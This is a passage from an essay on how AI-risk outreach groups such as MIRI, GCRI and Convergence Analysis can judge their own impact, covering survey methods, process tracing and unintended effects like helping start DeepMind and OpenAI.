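The first contact also need not be the one that mattered. In its *EA Survey 2020*, a large survey of effective altruists, Rethink Priorities therefore asked people where they first heard of the movement and, separately, what was important in getting them involved. Of those who joined in 2020, 17.1 per cent had first heard of it from someone they knew, 16.5 per cent from 80,000 Hours and 15.2 per cent from a podcast. Podcasts had been the first contact for only about 3 per cent of those who joined before 2017, and Sam Harris's podcast alone accounted for more than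 half of the later rise. An organisation that planned its outreach in 2016 by asking existing supporters how they first heard of the movement would have seen little reason to approach him.

### Silence after a talk

Tracing starts from someone who helped, but MIRI also had to interpret cases where nobody did. It heard of no new help resulting from five of its six talks in 2013, and Muehlhauser counted this as some evidence that those five talks had achieved nothing.

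Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives an idea of how much. Suppose that a useful talk has a 0.7 chance of leaving no trace within a year, because listeners act slowly or never tell the speaker. A useless talk has a 0.95 chance of leaving none. In the other 5 per cent of cases, someone who would have donated anyway happens to mention it. A speaker who was 50 per cent confident that the talk was useful, and who hears nothing for a year, should now put the probability at

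(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42

A year without a trace therefore lowers the speaker's confidence that the talk was useful only from 50 to 42 per cent. A trace would raise it to 86 per cent, because a useful talk is six times as likely as a useless one to leave a trace (0.3 against 0.05).

If each talk is an independent test, a speaker who starts out 50 per cent confident that talks of this kind are useful at all should be only about 18 per cent confident after five talks with no word of any effect. But MIRI's talks were probably not independent tests. If it had no means of hearing about a Stanford student who quietly changed her research topic, it would also have missed an engineer at Facebook who did the same. One gap in MIRI's information could explain why it heard nothing after all five talks, and in that case the fifth adds very little evidence to the first.

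The length of the wait matters as well. Muehlhauser was writing in January 2014 about talks from the previous year. If even a useful talk has a 0.9 probability of producing no visible effect in the first few months, hearing nothing lowers the speaker's confidence that the talk was useful only to 49 per cent. MIRI could have made silence more informative by emailing all 145 or so listeners after a year. If it would then have missed the effects of a useful talk only one time in five, hearing nothing would have lowered its confidence to 17 per cent.

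### Open Philanthropy's survey of influences

Open Philanthropy asked a similar question to Muehlhauser's, but much more thoroughly. Between September and November 2020 it surveyed people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on long-term problems such as the risks from AI and engineered pandemics. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that it wanted to know which organisations, writings and individuals had helped these people towards this work, so that it could make better grants.

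Advisers recommended people whose careers they thought especially valuable. As a guide, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to its survey and offered each $200, and 217 completed the form, which probably took about three hours. Because 90 per cent replied, the few who did not could hardly have changed the results. The choice of whom to invite was a bigger problem. As Rose points out, the survey mostly recorded success stories. People who met the same ideas and were put off for good were not invited, so the answers cannot show how many there were.

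Respondents to the survey first answered an open question about which four things in their lives had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar background and ability. About half of their 867 answers, such as a supportive family or an open mind, had no clear connection with effective altruism or related communities. Open Philanthropy could assign 38 per cent of the answers to a particular organisation, piece of writing, discussion group or person. Of these, roughly 40 per cent went to organisations, 30 per cent to people the respondents had dealt with directly, 15 per cent to writings and 10 per cent to groups.

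Respondents then rated a list of 34 influences, including MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave an influence 1 point for each person it had helped slightly, 3 for each it had helped and 10 for each it had helped a lot, with the same numbers of negative points for harm. The best influence scored about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none received more than a tenth of the total. Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be over 100 times as effective as the rest. The points probably understate the differences, because someone who owes an entire career to one book can give it only ten times as much credit as something that helped slightly.

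The two kinds of question gave different results, and Open Philanthropy's own score differed the most. It came first or second when respondents worked from the list, but 13th or 15th when they had to name influences unprompted. Courtesy is one likely reason, since Open Philanthropy funded much of the field and knew who had filled in each form. Some respondents may also have credited it for its grants to other organisations on the list. Open Philanthropy advised readers to ignore most of its own ranking. It also suspected that people sometimes answered whether they liked an organisation when asked whether it had helped them.

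The answers also relied on memory. On average, respondents had first heard of these ideas at about 20 and thought that 16 would have been the best age. Open Philanthropy accepted that they might remember their teenage selves as too sympathetic, or want to seem like people who had always cared, but it still took the answers as meaningful support for outreach to schools. The same biases could have affected Muehlhauser's conversations. A donor who admires Yudkowsky may well remember the novel as a turning point, and might also say so out of politeness because Muehlhauser was MIRI's director.

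The survey was also not completely independent of the organisations it assessed. Leaders of MIRI, 80,000 Hours and others commented on its design, and some of the advisers who recommended respondents worked for organisations on the list. Open Philanthropy also gave more weight to people whose careers it considered more valuable. This weighting greatly improved OpenAI's results, because OpenAI's employees tended to have high weights and to rate their employer highly. MIRI and CFAR ran some programmes jointly. Open Philanthropy split the credit for these equally, which is reasonable, but it did so on the recommendation of Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR.

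Despite these faults, the survey supports part of what MIRI believed in 2013. Yudkowsky's writings were among the few influences that did well on most measures, along with the works of Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer, 80,000 Hours, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for Effective Altruism and local groups. The survey also suggests that MIRI may have overlooked the people who passed those writings on. For 79 of the 217 respondents, the first contact with these ideas involved somebody they knew. No individual had introduced more than two respondents, so a tally of organisations and books could easily leave these people out.

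### Testing the claim about the novel

Evaluators of aid and policy have developed more formal methods for cases without a control group. In contribution analysis, they write down a programme's theory of change, collect evidence for each step, list whatever else could explain the result, and keep looking for evidence where the argument is weakest. In outcome harvesting, they start with changes that have already happened and work backwards, describing who did what differently and how the programme may have contributed, then ask people outside the programme to confirm the account. In process tracing, they examine a single case closely and ask what evidence they would expect to find if each explanation were true.

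INCLUDE, a platform for research on development policy, similarly recommends working out a theory of change after the event and identifying how attitudes, behaviour or policy actually changed. It warns that the process may not be linear.

Process tracing suits the claim that the novel brought MIRI supporters, because the claim has several steps. Someone with no connection to MIRI finds the novel, keeps reading, moves on to Less Wrong or the Sequences, accepts the case made there about AI, and donates or does research.

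Some evidence is necessary for the claim but does little to prove it. Process tracers call this a hoop test, because an explanation has to jump through it. The supporter must have read the novel before supporting MIRI. Yudkowsky began to publish it in 2010, so it can't explain the support of anyone who was already donating by then. There must also have been a path from the novel to the case about AI. The claim passes this second test, because over a fifth of the people who answered the 2012 Less Wrong survey had come to the site through the novel.

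Process tracers call evidence a smoking gun when it would be very unlikely if the claim were false. An example would be a dated forum post in which a reader says they had never heard of MIRI until they finished the novel last month, followed by that reader's first donation. Suppose an evaluator would find such a post in 20 per cent of cases where the claim is true and 1 per cent of cases where it is false. Finding one would raise a 50 per cent belief to 95 per cent, while failing to find one would lower it only to 45 per cent. Muehlhauser probably had conversations that came close to this standard, but he published a ranking of first contacts rather than the stories.

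The strongest rival explanation is that the same people would have arrived anyway. Someone who enjoys a long novel about reasoning may have friends who read Less Wrong, and a friend may have recommended the novel. Open Philanthropy faced this problem when it sorted its respondents' first contacts. If a friend had merely mentioned the novel, and the respondent then loved it and spent a long time on Less Wrong, Rose credited the novel. He reasoned that almost anyone could have mentioned it, but no other book could have replaced it. He also thought this distinction might be a mistake. The friend was replaceable only if somebody else would have recommended the novel.

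The novel therefore seems to have led some supporters to MIRI. The number who would have come without it is unknown, although MIRI could have learned more by asking them whether they already knew anybody on Less Wrong.

### Judging the advocates

Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation official, doubt that formal evaluation methods are much use for judging political campaigns. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they compare two American campaigns. Supporters of health-care reform spent decades on research, coalitions and local organising, and Congress passed a law in 2010. Supporters of a limit on carbon emissions made a comparable effort, backed by a former vice-president and an Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mostly luck. An evaluator who studied only the health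 campaign would have recommended tactics that had failed in the carbon campaign.

Tactics can also stop working as opponents learn and other groups copy them. Mass telephone calls to Congress, for example, worked until everybody organised them. Teles and Schmitt conclude that funders should judge the people rather than the single campaign, by asking whether an organisation notices when politics changes, adapts, and has the trust of others in its field. Funders should also back many different approaches, accept that most will fail, and judge the whole collection over as long a period as possible. Like an intelligence analyst, an evaluator of this kind combines official figures with insiders' accounts and knows which insiders to doubt.

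In a reply also published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, practising evaluators agreed that campaigns rarely go to plan, but objected that their profession offers more than controlled trials. They help campaigners state their assumptions at the start, so that everyone can later see which were wrong. This seems a sensible compromise, because an organisation that abandons its plan early can still learn from having written it down.

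Trained judgement has a further weakness when the subject is AI risk. Intelligence analysts improve because they eventually learn that some of their judgements were wrong, but nobody can observe whether a group prevented extinction. The group's funder can learn only whether it was right about smaller matters, such as how a particular minister would vote, and has to hope that its skill in these carries over to larger ones.

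The AI safety field is also small, and its members are often both friends and competitors for the same money. Teles and Schmitt warn that peers judge their competitors too harshly and their friends too kindly. They add that all advocates have strong reasons to exaggerate their own importance, which makes annual reports poor evidence of outcomes.

### Outputs and outcomes in two organisations' reports

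The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American research group that studies threats including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. In GCRI's *2018 Annual Report*, its director, Seth Baum, describes papers on nuclear war, asteroids and misinformation about superintelligence, and talks with senior congressional staff about AI and national security. He says the talks had a "tangible impact" on the policy discussion by raising concern about unintended harm. In a summary for effective altruists, GCRI listed its output for the year as six papers and the outreach to Congress. It called this unusually cost-effective for the equivalent of about one and a half full-time workers and a budget of around $140,000.

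The papers are outputs, and anyone can check that they exist. The change in the policy discussion is an outcome, but Baum's report gives no evidence for it, such as a changed document or a congressional aide's account. He may have had good reasons not to name the staff involved. Even so, the claim of cost-effectiveness is based on a low cost per output. GCRI was trying to raise $1.5 million at the time, more than ten times the budget it had just described.

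In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum listed five publications, advice to 23 people who wanted to enter the field, 16 introductions and three fellows under the heading "2024 Outputs". GCRI produced about as many publications in 2024 as in 2018. But Baum had thought in 2018 that GCRI might be about to grow, and by the end of 2024 he was the only member of its core team. He took full responsibility for its size and said he had considered closing it.

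The other core member had left for a job on risk management at the US Department of Homeland Security. GCRI reported this as a loss, but Teles and Schmitt would count it as a benefit, since they think an organisation benefits others when its staff move on to influential posts. If he applies GCRI's ideas there, his departure may matter more than any of the five publications, but he might have taken the same job even if he had never worked at GCRI.

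In 2024, Convergence Analysis, a think tank with nine staff and a budget of $950,000, published 20 articles and held a conference on the economic effects of AI for 25 experts. It also made the bolder claim that its research had shaped regulation on two continents.

| Claim by Convergence Analysis | Kind | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 articles, a conference, 23 podcast episodes | Output | The work itself |
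| 184,000 views on TikTok | Audience reached | Viewing data, though no change in belief follows from them |
| A report became part of a training course on AI governance | Outcome | The course's reading list |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes its recommendations and wording | Outcome | Drafts from before and after its advice |
| Its advice directly informed a proposed American rule on reporting by AI developers | Outcome | Dates, and an official's account |
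| A proposal for a register of AI chips reached a committee of the House of Representatives | Outcome | The committee's papers |

The claim about the European code is the most valuable, and outcome harvesting would suit it well. An evaluator could find the sentence, check that it was missing from the draft before Convergence gave its advice, look for other groups that had suggested the same thing, and ask one of the drafters where it came from. Convergence does not quote the wording in its review, so readers can't begin this check. The code was still a draft when the review appeared in March 2025, so the drafters could have removed the sentence later.

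The American claim is less clear. Convergence's summary says that its advice directly informed the proposed rule, but its list of achievements says only that it consulted on the rule. The second claim is weaker, because commenting on a proposal is much easier than shaping one. Convergence also credits its influence to a report from October 2024, but officials had already written the proposal by then, so the report could have influenced it only if they saw it earlier. Convergence acknowledges that the House set aside the chip register proposal.

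The audience figures contain a similar slip. Convergence mentions 184,000 viewers in one place and 184,000 views in another. These are different measures, because one person can watch several clips. None of this shows that its influence was small, but Convergence was seeking $440,000 to keep operating until the end of the year, so it had a strong incentive to choose the more impressive phrase.

Cost per publication would be a bad way to compare GCRI and Convergence. GCRI spent about $23,000 on each of its six papers in 2018, assuming its work with Congress cost nothing, and Convergence spent $47,500 on each article, but one useful sentence in a European code could be worth more than all 26 publications. *Advocacy Evaluation* (2012), an article on health campaigns, argues more generally that counting visits and fact sheets is necessary but is weak evidence of whether an advocate changed a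 policymaker's attitude or actions.

### Causes other than outreach

Even where attitudes have clearly changed, an organisation has to consider what else could have changed them. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), credited MIRI's outreach with positive attention and even endorsements from people such as Hawking, Musk and Russell, but MIRI itself gave most of the credit for that year's publicity to others. Malo (2016), in *2015 in review*, attributed the continued growth of interest in 2015 to the response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and to a conference held by the Future of Life Institute.

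Both accounts can be partly right. MIRI's staff had spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of *Superintelligence*, and Alexander believed the book drew on MIRI's ideas. If the book persuaded a scientist, some of the credit may belong to MIRI, but nobody knows how different the book would have been without those comments.

ChatGPT is a much larger rival cause. After November 2022, millions of people used a system that could hold a conversation, and this could make them wonder where the technology was going without any book or talk. An organisation that started a campaign that winter would have seen concern rise whatever it did. Suppose the share of worried residents rose from 20 to 40 per cent in towns where it ran advertisements, and from 20 to 36 per cent in similar towns where it did not. The campaign would then account for only 4 of the 20 points. Surveys in both sets of towns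 would have shown this, but an organisation that surveyed only its own audience could have credited the campaign with the whole rise.

It may also be wrong to treat credit as separate shares that add up. An event can make people pay attention, while earlier outreach affects how they explain it. ChatGPT might have seemed like a warning to someone who had read Bostrom, but an amusing toy to someone who had never heard of AI risk. *Advocacy Evaluation* gives a comparable example from public health, in which a news report about the spread of diabetes suddenly makes it possible to pass a stalled law, but only if someone has already prepared a proposal.

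The AI incidents of 2026 raise the same difficulty. They would have alarmed people even if MIRI had never published anything, but outreach may have influenced the company insiders who spoke out that September. To check, an evaluator could ask Coxon, and the employees who called for a slowdown, when they first became worried, and compare their answers with what they wrote at the time. Some may have read the Sequences as students, and others may have become worried only through their own work on the systems.

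Dates can settle a few of these questions. Senator Sanders spoke at a forum on the existential threat of AI in April 2026, so the resignation and the appeals of September cannot have first interested him in the subject. They may still explain why he and Casar introduced their bill when they did.

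## Effects that outreach organisations did not want

An organisation that helped raise public interest in AI may be partly to blame for what interested people did next. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the post, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced, he said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the London company DeepMind get funding, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

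Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, a critic. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) notes that Altman also suggested Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, although Yudkowsky had said that OpenAI's creation made him cry alone at night. But Altman's post makes factual claims, and interviews, emails and court testimony provide evidence about them.

### From a warning to a company

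Warnings about advanced AI can make building it first look like a duty. Listeners may reach this conclusion if they accept that the technology will decide humanity's future and that a careless developer could cause a catastrophe, but also think that nobody can stop it and trust themselves more than the people now in the lead. MIRI's early message did little to discourage this conclusion, since in 2013 its leaders were still discussing whether MIRI should build a Friendly AI itself.

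Altman made almost exactly this argument in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

The argument leaves out how a new competitor affects the others. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if the leading company builds AGI, and 10 per cent if a more careful newcomer does. With an even chance of either finishing first, the newcomer's entry lowers the risk to 15 per cent. But if competition makes both of them hurry, and this raises each figure by half, the risk becomes

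(0.5 × 30%) + (0.5 × 15%) = 22.5%

With these invented figures, the newcomer makes the world more dangerous if the race raises both risks by more than a third, even though its founder is right about being more careful than the leader.

### DeepMind

In 2010 Demis Hassabis and two colleagues were looking for money to start building AGI, when few investors were interested in AI. All three had some connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. Thiel and his investment firm put in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became DeepMind's first major investors.

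Hassabis also spoke that year at MIRI's Singularity Summit, so the Summit probably helped bring him and Thiel together. The introduction and the investment are well documented, but the claim that DeepMind would have failed or started much later without them is an inference. Hassabis already had a plan to build AGI when he met MIRI's circle, and since he prepared for a year to meet Thiel, he would presumably have tried other investors too.

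AI also became much easier to fund within a few years. In late 2012, after a breakthrough in image recognition, Geoffrey Hinton and two students auctioned their services to technology companies, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. If DeepMind could have raised money by then without Yudkowsky's help, the introduction gave the company a head start of about two years at most. But even a short head start may have mattered, because DeepMind used the time to gather researchers and build the game-playing system that attracted Google.

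Hassabis himself later used a warning to win over an investor. Over lunch, Musk told him about a plan to escape the Earth's dangers by settling Mars, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow and destroy humanity there. Musk had not thought of this. Metz and colleagues report that he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

### OpenAI

Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 helped to start OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reports that OpenAI's founders chose to make it a non-profit in response to the sale, because they feared Google's lead would become a monopoly. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI launched, Musk wrote to a colleague that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

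Musk gave a more dramatic account in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its original mission. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that Page, a co-founder of Google, had said it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity as long as AI survived.

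The dates do not fit this account very well. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Altman had proposed the new laboratory in May, and Musk agreed to a detailed plan on 24 June. If these dates are right, the quarrel can't have given anyone the idea for the laboratory, though it may have strengthened Musk's commitment.

Altman's testimony put more weight on who would control the technology. He said that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Both men had reasons to describe the founding in a way that helped their case. The jury did not decide between their accounts, because it found that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit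 against OpenAI*). The emails from 2015 are better evidence because the founders wrote them before they fell out, although the parties to a dispute chose many of those that became public.

Worry about dangerous AI therefore clearly contributed to OpenAI's founding, as did fear of Google's power. It is less certain how much of that worry came from outreach organisations. Musk had heard at least one version of the warning from Hassabis, whose company was seeking investment from him. Altman credited Yudkowsky, but he did so eight years later and may have been joking.

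Nobody knows how AI would have developed without OpenAI. In *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities*, a discussion on Less Wrong, one commenter thinks that OpenAI sped up progress but asks whether warnings have had any other effect as large. Another expects market forces to produce AGI eventually anyway. Google already had far more money and computing power than OpenAI, so research would have continued. But Google hurried out its own chatbot only after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that OpenAI at least made the public race start earlier.

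### What worried founders did about safety

The founders' fears also affected how they ran their companies. DeepMind's founders would sell only to a buyer that ruled out military uses and accepted an independent ethics board. Facebook offered more money but refused the conditions, and the founders sold to Google for $650 million. Mustafa Suleyman, another founder, saw no contradiction in building a technology he considered dangerous, because he wanted its benefits and thought the task was to reduce the harm.

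These companies later hired safety researchers, and their leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A company run by someone with Page's views, as Musk described them, might have done neither. Critics could also influence worried founders. In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk that publishing all of OpenAI's work might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, answered that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

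The safeguards proved weaker than the founders had hoped. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 because it no longer trusted him, then took him back within days under pressure from investors and staff. Concern about safety also produced another competitor. A group led by Dario Amodei left OpenAI because they thought it was too commercial, and in 2021 they started Anthropic, meaning to build AI under tight controls. Anthropic later accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. The reply about safety researchers is strongest if the companies would have existed anyway, because concern about safety would then have improved them without adding to the race.

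### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

Other critics think warnings about extinction do harm by drawing attention away from damage that AI already does. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that wealthy countries' focus on extinction intensifies investment in the digital economy at the expense of poorer countries. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts this, arguing that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, and that even if talk of extinction did attract investors, it need not distract anyone from present harms.

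In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on individuals. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, recruited through Prolific and balanced for gender and political ideology.

| Experiment | Date in 2024 | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February | 3,000 Americans |
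| Study 2 | 21 May | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| Study 3 | 13 June | 4,800 Americans |

Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

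Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and in Study 1 they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms by 0.18 points. Participants in every group of Study 3 thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

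One result points the other way: in Study 2, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the studies, and with that many tests three or four would look significant by chance even if none of the effects were real. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of significance (P = 0.051). In Study 3, the ratings were 0.11 points higher instead, with a margin of error from roughly 0.2 lower to 0.4 higher. A large loss of concern about immediate harms therefore seems unlikely, at least straight after people read a few headlines.

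The experiments did not measure the effects of months of news coverage. They also let participants worry about every risk at once, whereas a parliament with little time for AI has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the results as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the question still open for institutions, funding and regulators. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the results as a refutation of the whole objection. Someone could test for distraction in institutions by comparing how much committee time and research money went to bias or fraud before and after 2023, though ChatGPT would complicate that comparison as well.

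### Credibility, attention and party politics

Early warnings can damage an organisation's credibility even if they later prove right, because a politician who hears one ten years too early may remember the speaker as an alarmist. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), Musk told jurors that he had tried to warn President Obama about AI, but that AI was not yet good enough "to seem scary smart".

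Outreach organisations have relied heavily on warnings from AI companies' founders and executives, which a sceptical listener can easily take for advertising or an attack on a rival. Musk, for example, was running his own AI company when he told the court that AI could kill everyone, and OpenAI's lawyer dismissed his suit as "sour grapes". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thought the trial made none of those involved look good, and said that the public's view of AI was already "quite negative" and apparently getting worse.

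This growing hostility has not necessarily helped the campaign against extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argued in November 2025 that communication centred on existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. Some people in AI safety blame the field's habits for losing the competition for public attention. They complain that its articles and podcasts are too long for almost anyone outside the field, and that many of its members qualified the stark title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book instead of repeating it. These critics want the field to frighten people first and explain the uncertainties later.

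That plan might win attention, but it would risk losing the trust that the later explanation depends on. MIRI's refusal to soften its message is different because its leaders believe what they say. The September 2026 coverage also weakens the claim that the contest is lost.

Political polarisation could do more lasting damage. Suppose two parties are the same size and 60 per cent of each supports strict rules for AI. A campaign then raises support to 80 per cent in one party and lowers it to 40 per cent in the other. National support is still 60 per cent, but a law that needs votes from both parties is now much harder to pass.

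There is little sign so far that warnings about extinction have had this effect. The book's endorsers included Steve Bannon, from the populist right, and both Labour and Conservative MPs sponsored the British shutdown amendment. The American bill to ban superintelligence is less encouraging, since Sanders and Casar are both on the left. Endorsements and sponsorships are weak evidence about voters in any case. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology, but in their article they do not compare how people on the left and right responded.

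### Why self-reviews miss these effects

An ordinary review of outreach can miss its most important effect. Thiel gave MIRI $250,000 in the year to February 2014, which MIRI's fundraising review recorded as a success. A few years earlier, after Yudkowsky's introduction, he and his firm had put about nine times as much into DeepMind, an investment that a list of donations would not include. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute could count Musk's $10 million gift in 2015 as a good result of concern about AI, but he also gave OpenAI at least $38 million.

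Such effects also take years to appear. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel in 2010, OpenAI was founded in 2015, and ChatGPT came out in 2022. A review of the Summit written at the end of 2010 could have recorded only the introduction. By the time the consequences were visible, several other people's decisions had contributed to them, and MIRI had stopped running the conference.

Most of the people who could report the damage are also outside the audience that an organisation surveys. Neither MIRI's questions to its helpers nor Open Philanthropy's survey would reach a founder who heard the warning and started a company, a minister who decided that the subject was absurd, or a voter who turned against regulation because of who was asking for it. The viewer-minute formula allows negative scores, but it scores a video's message rather than what viewers conclude from it, so a clear warning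 that inspired someone to build AGI would still get full marks.

An organisation could correct some of this with little effort by recording which investors and founders it introduces, and looking up what they did five and ten years later. It could also ask staff at AI companies, including those who work on making systems more powerful, how they first became interested in AGI. It would still have to decide whether each company had made the world safer or more dangerous, and people in the field disagree about that. Its staff would also have a reason to prefer the answer that reflects better on the organisation, especially if donors will see the review.
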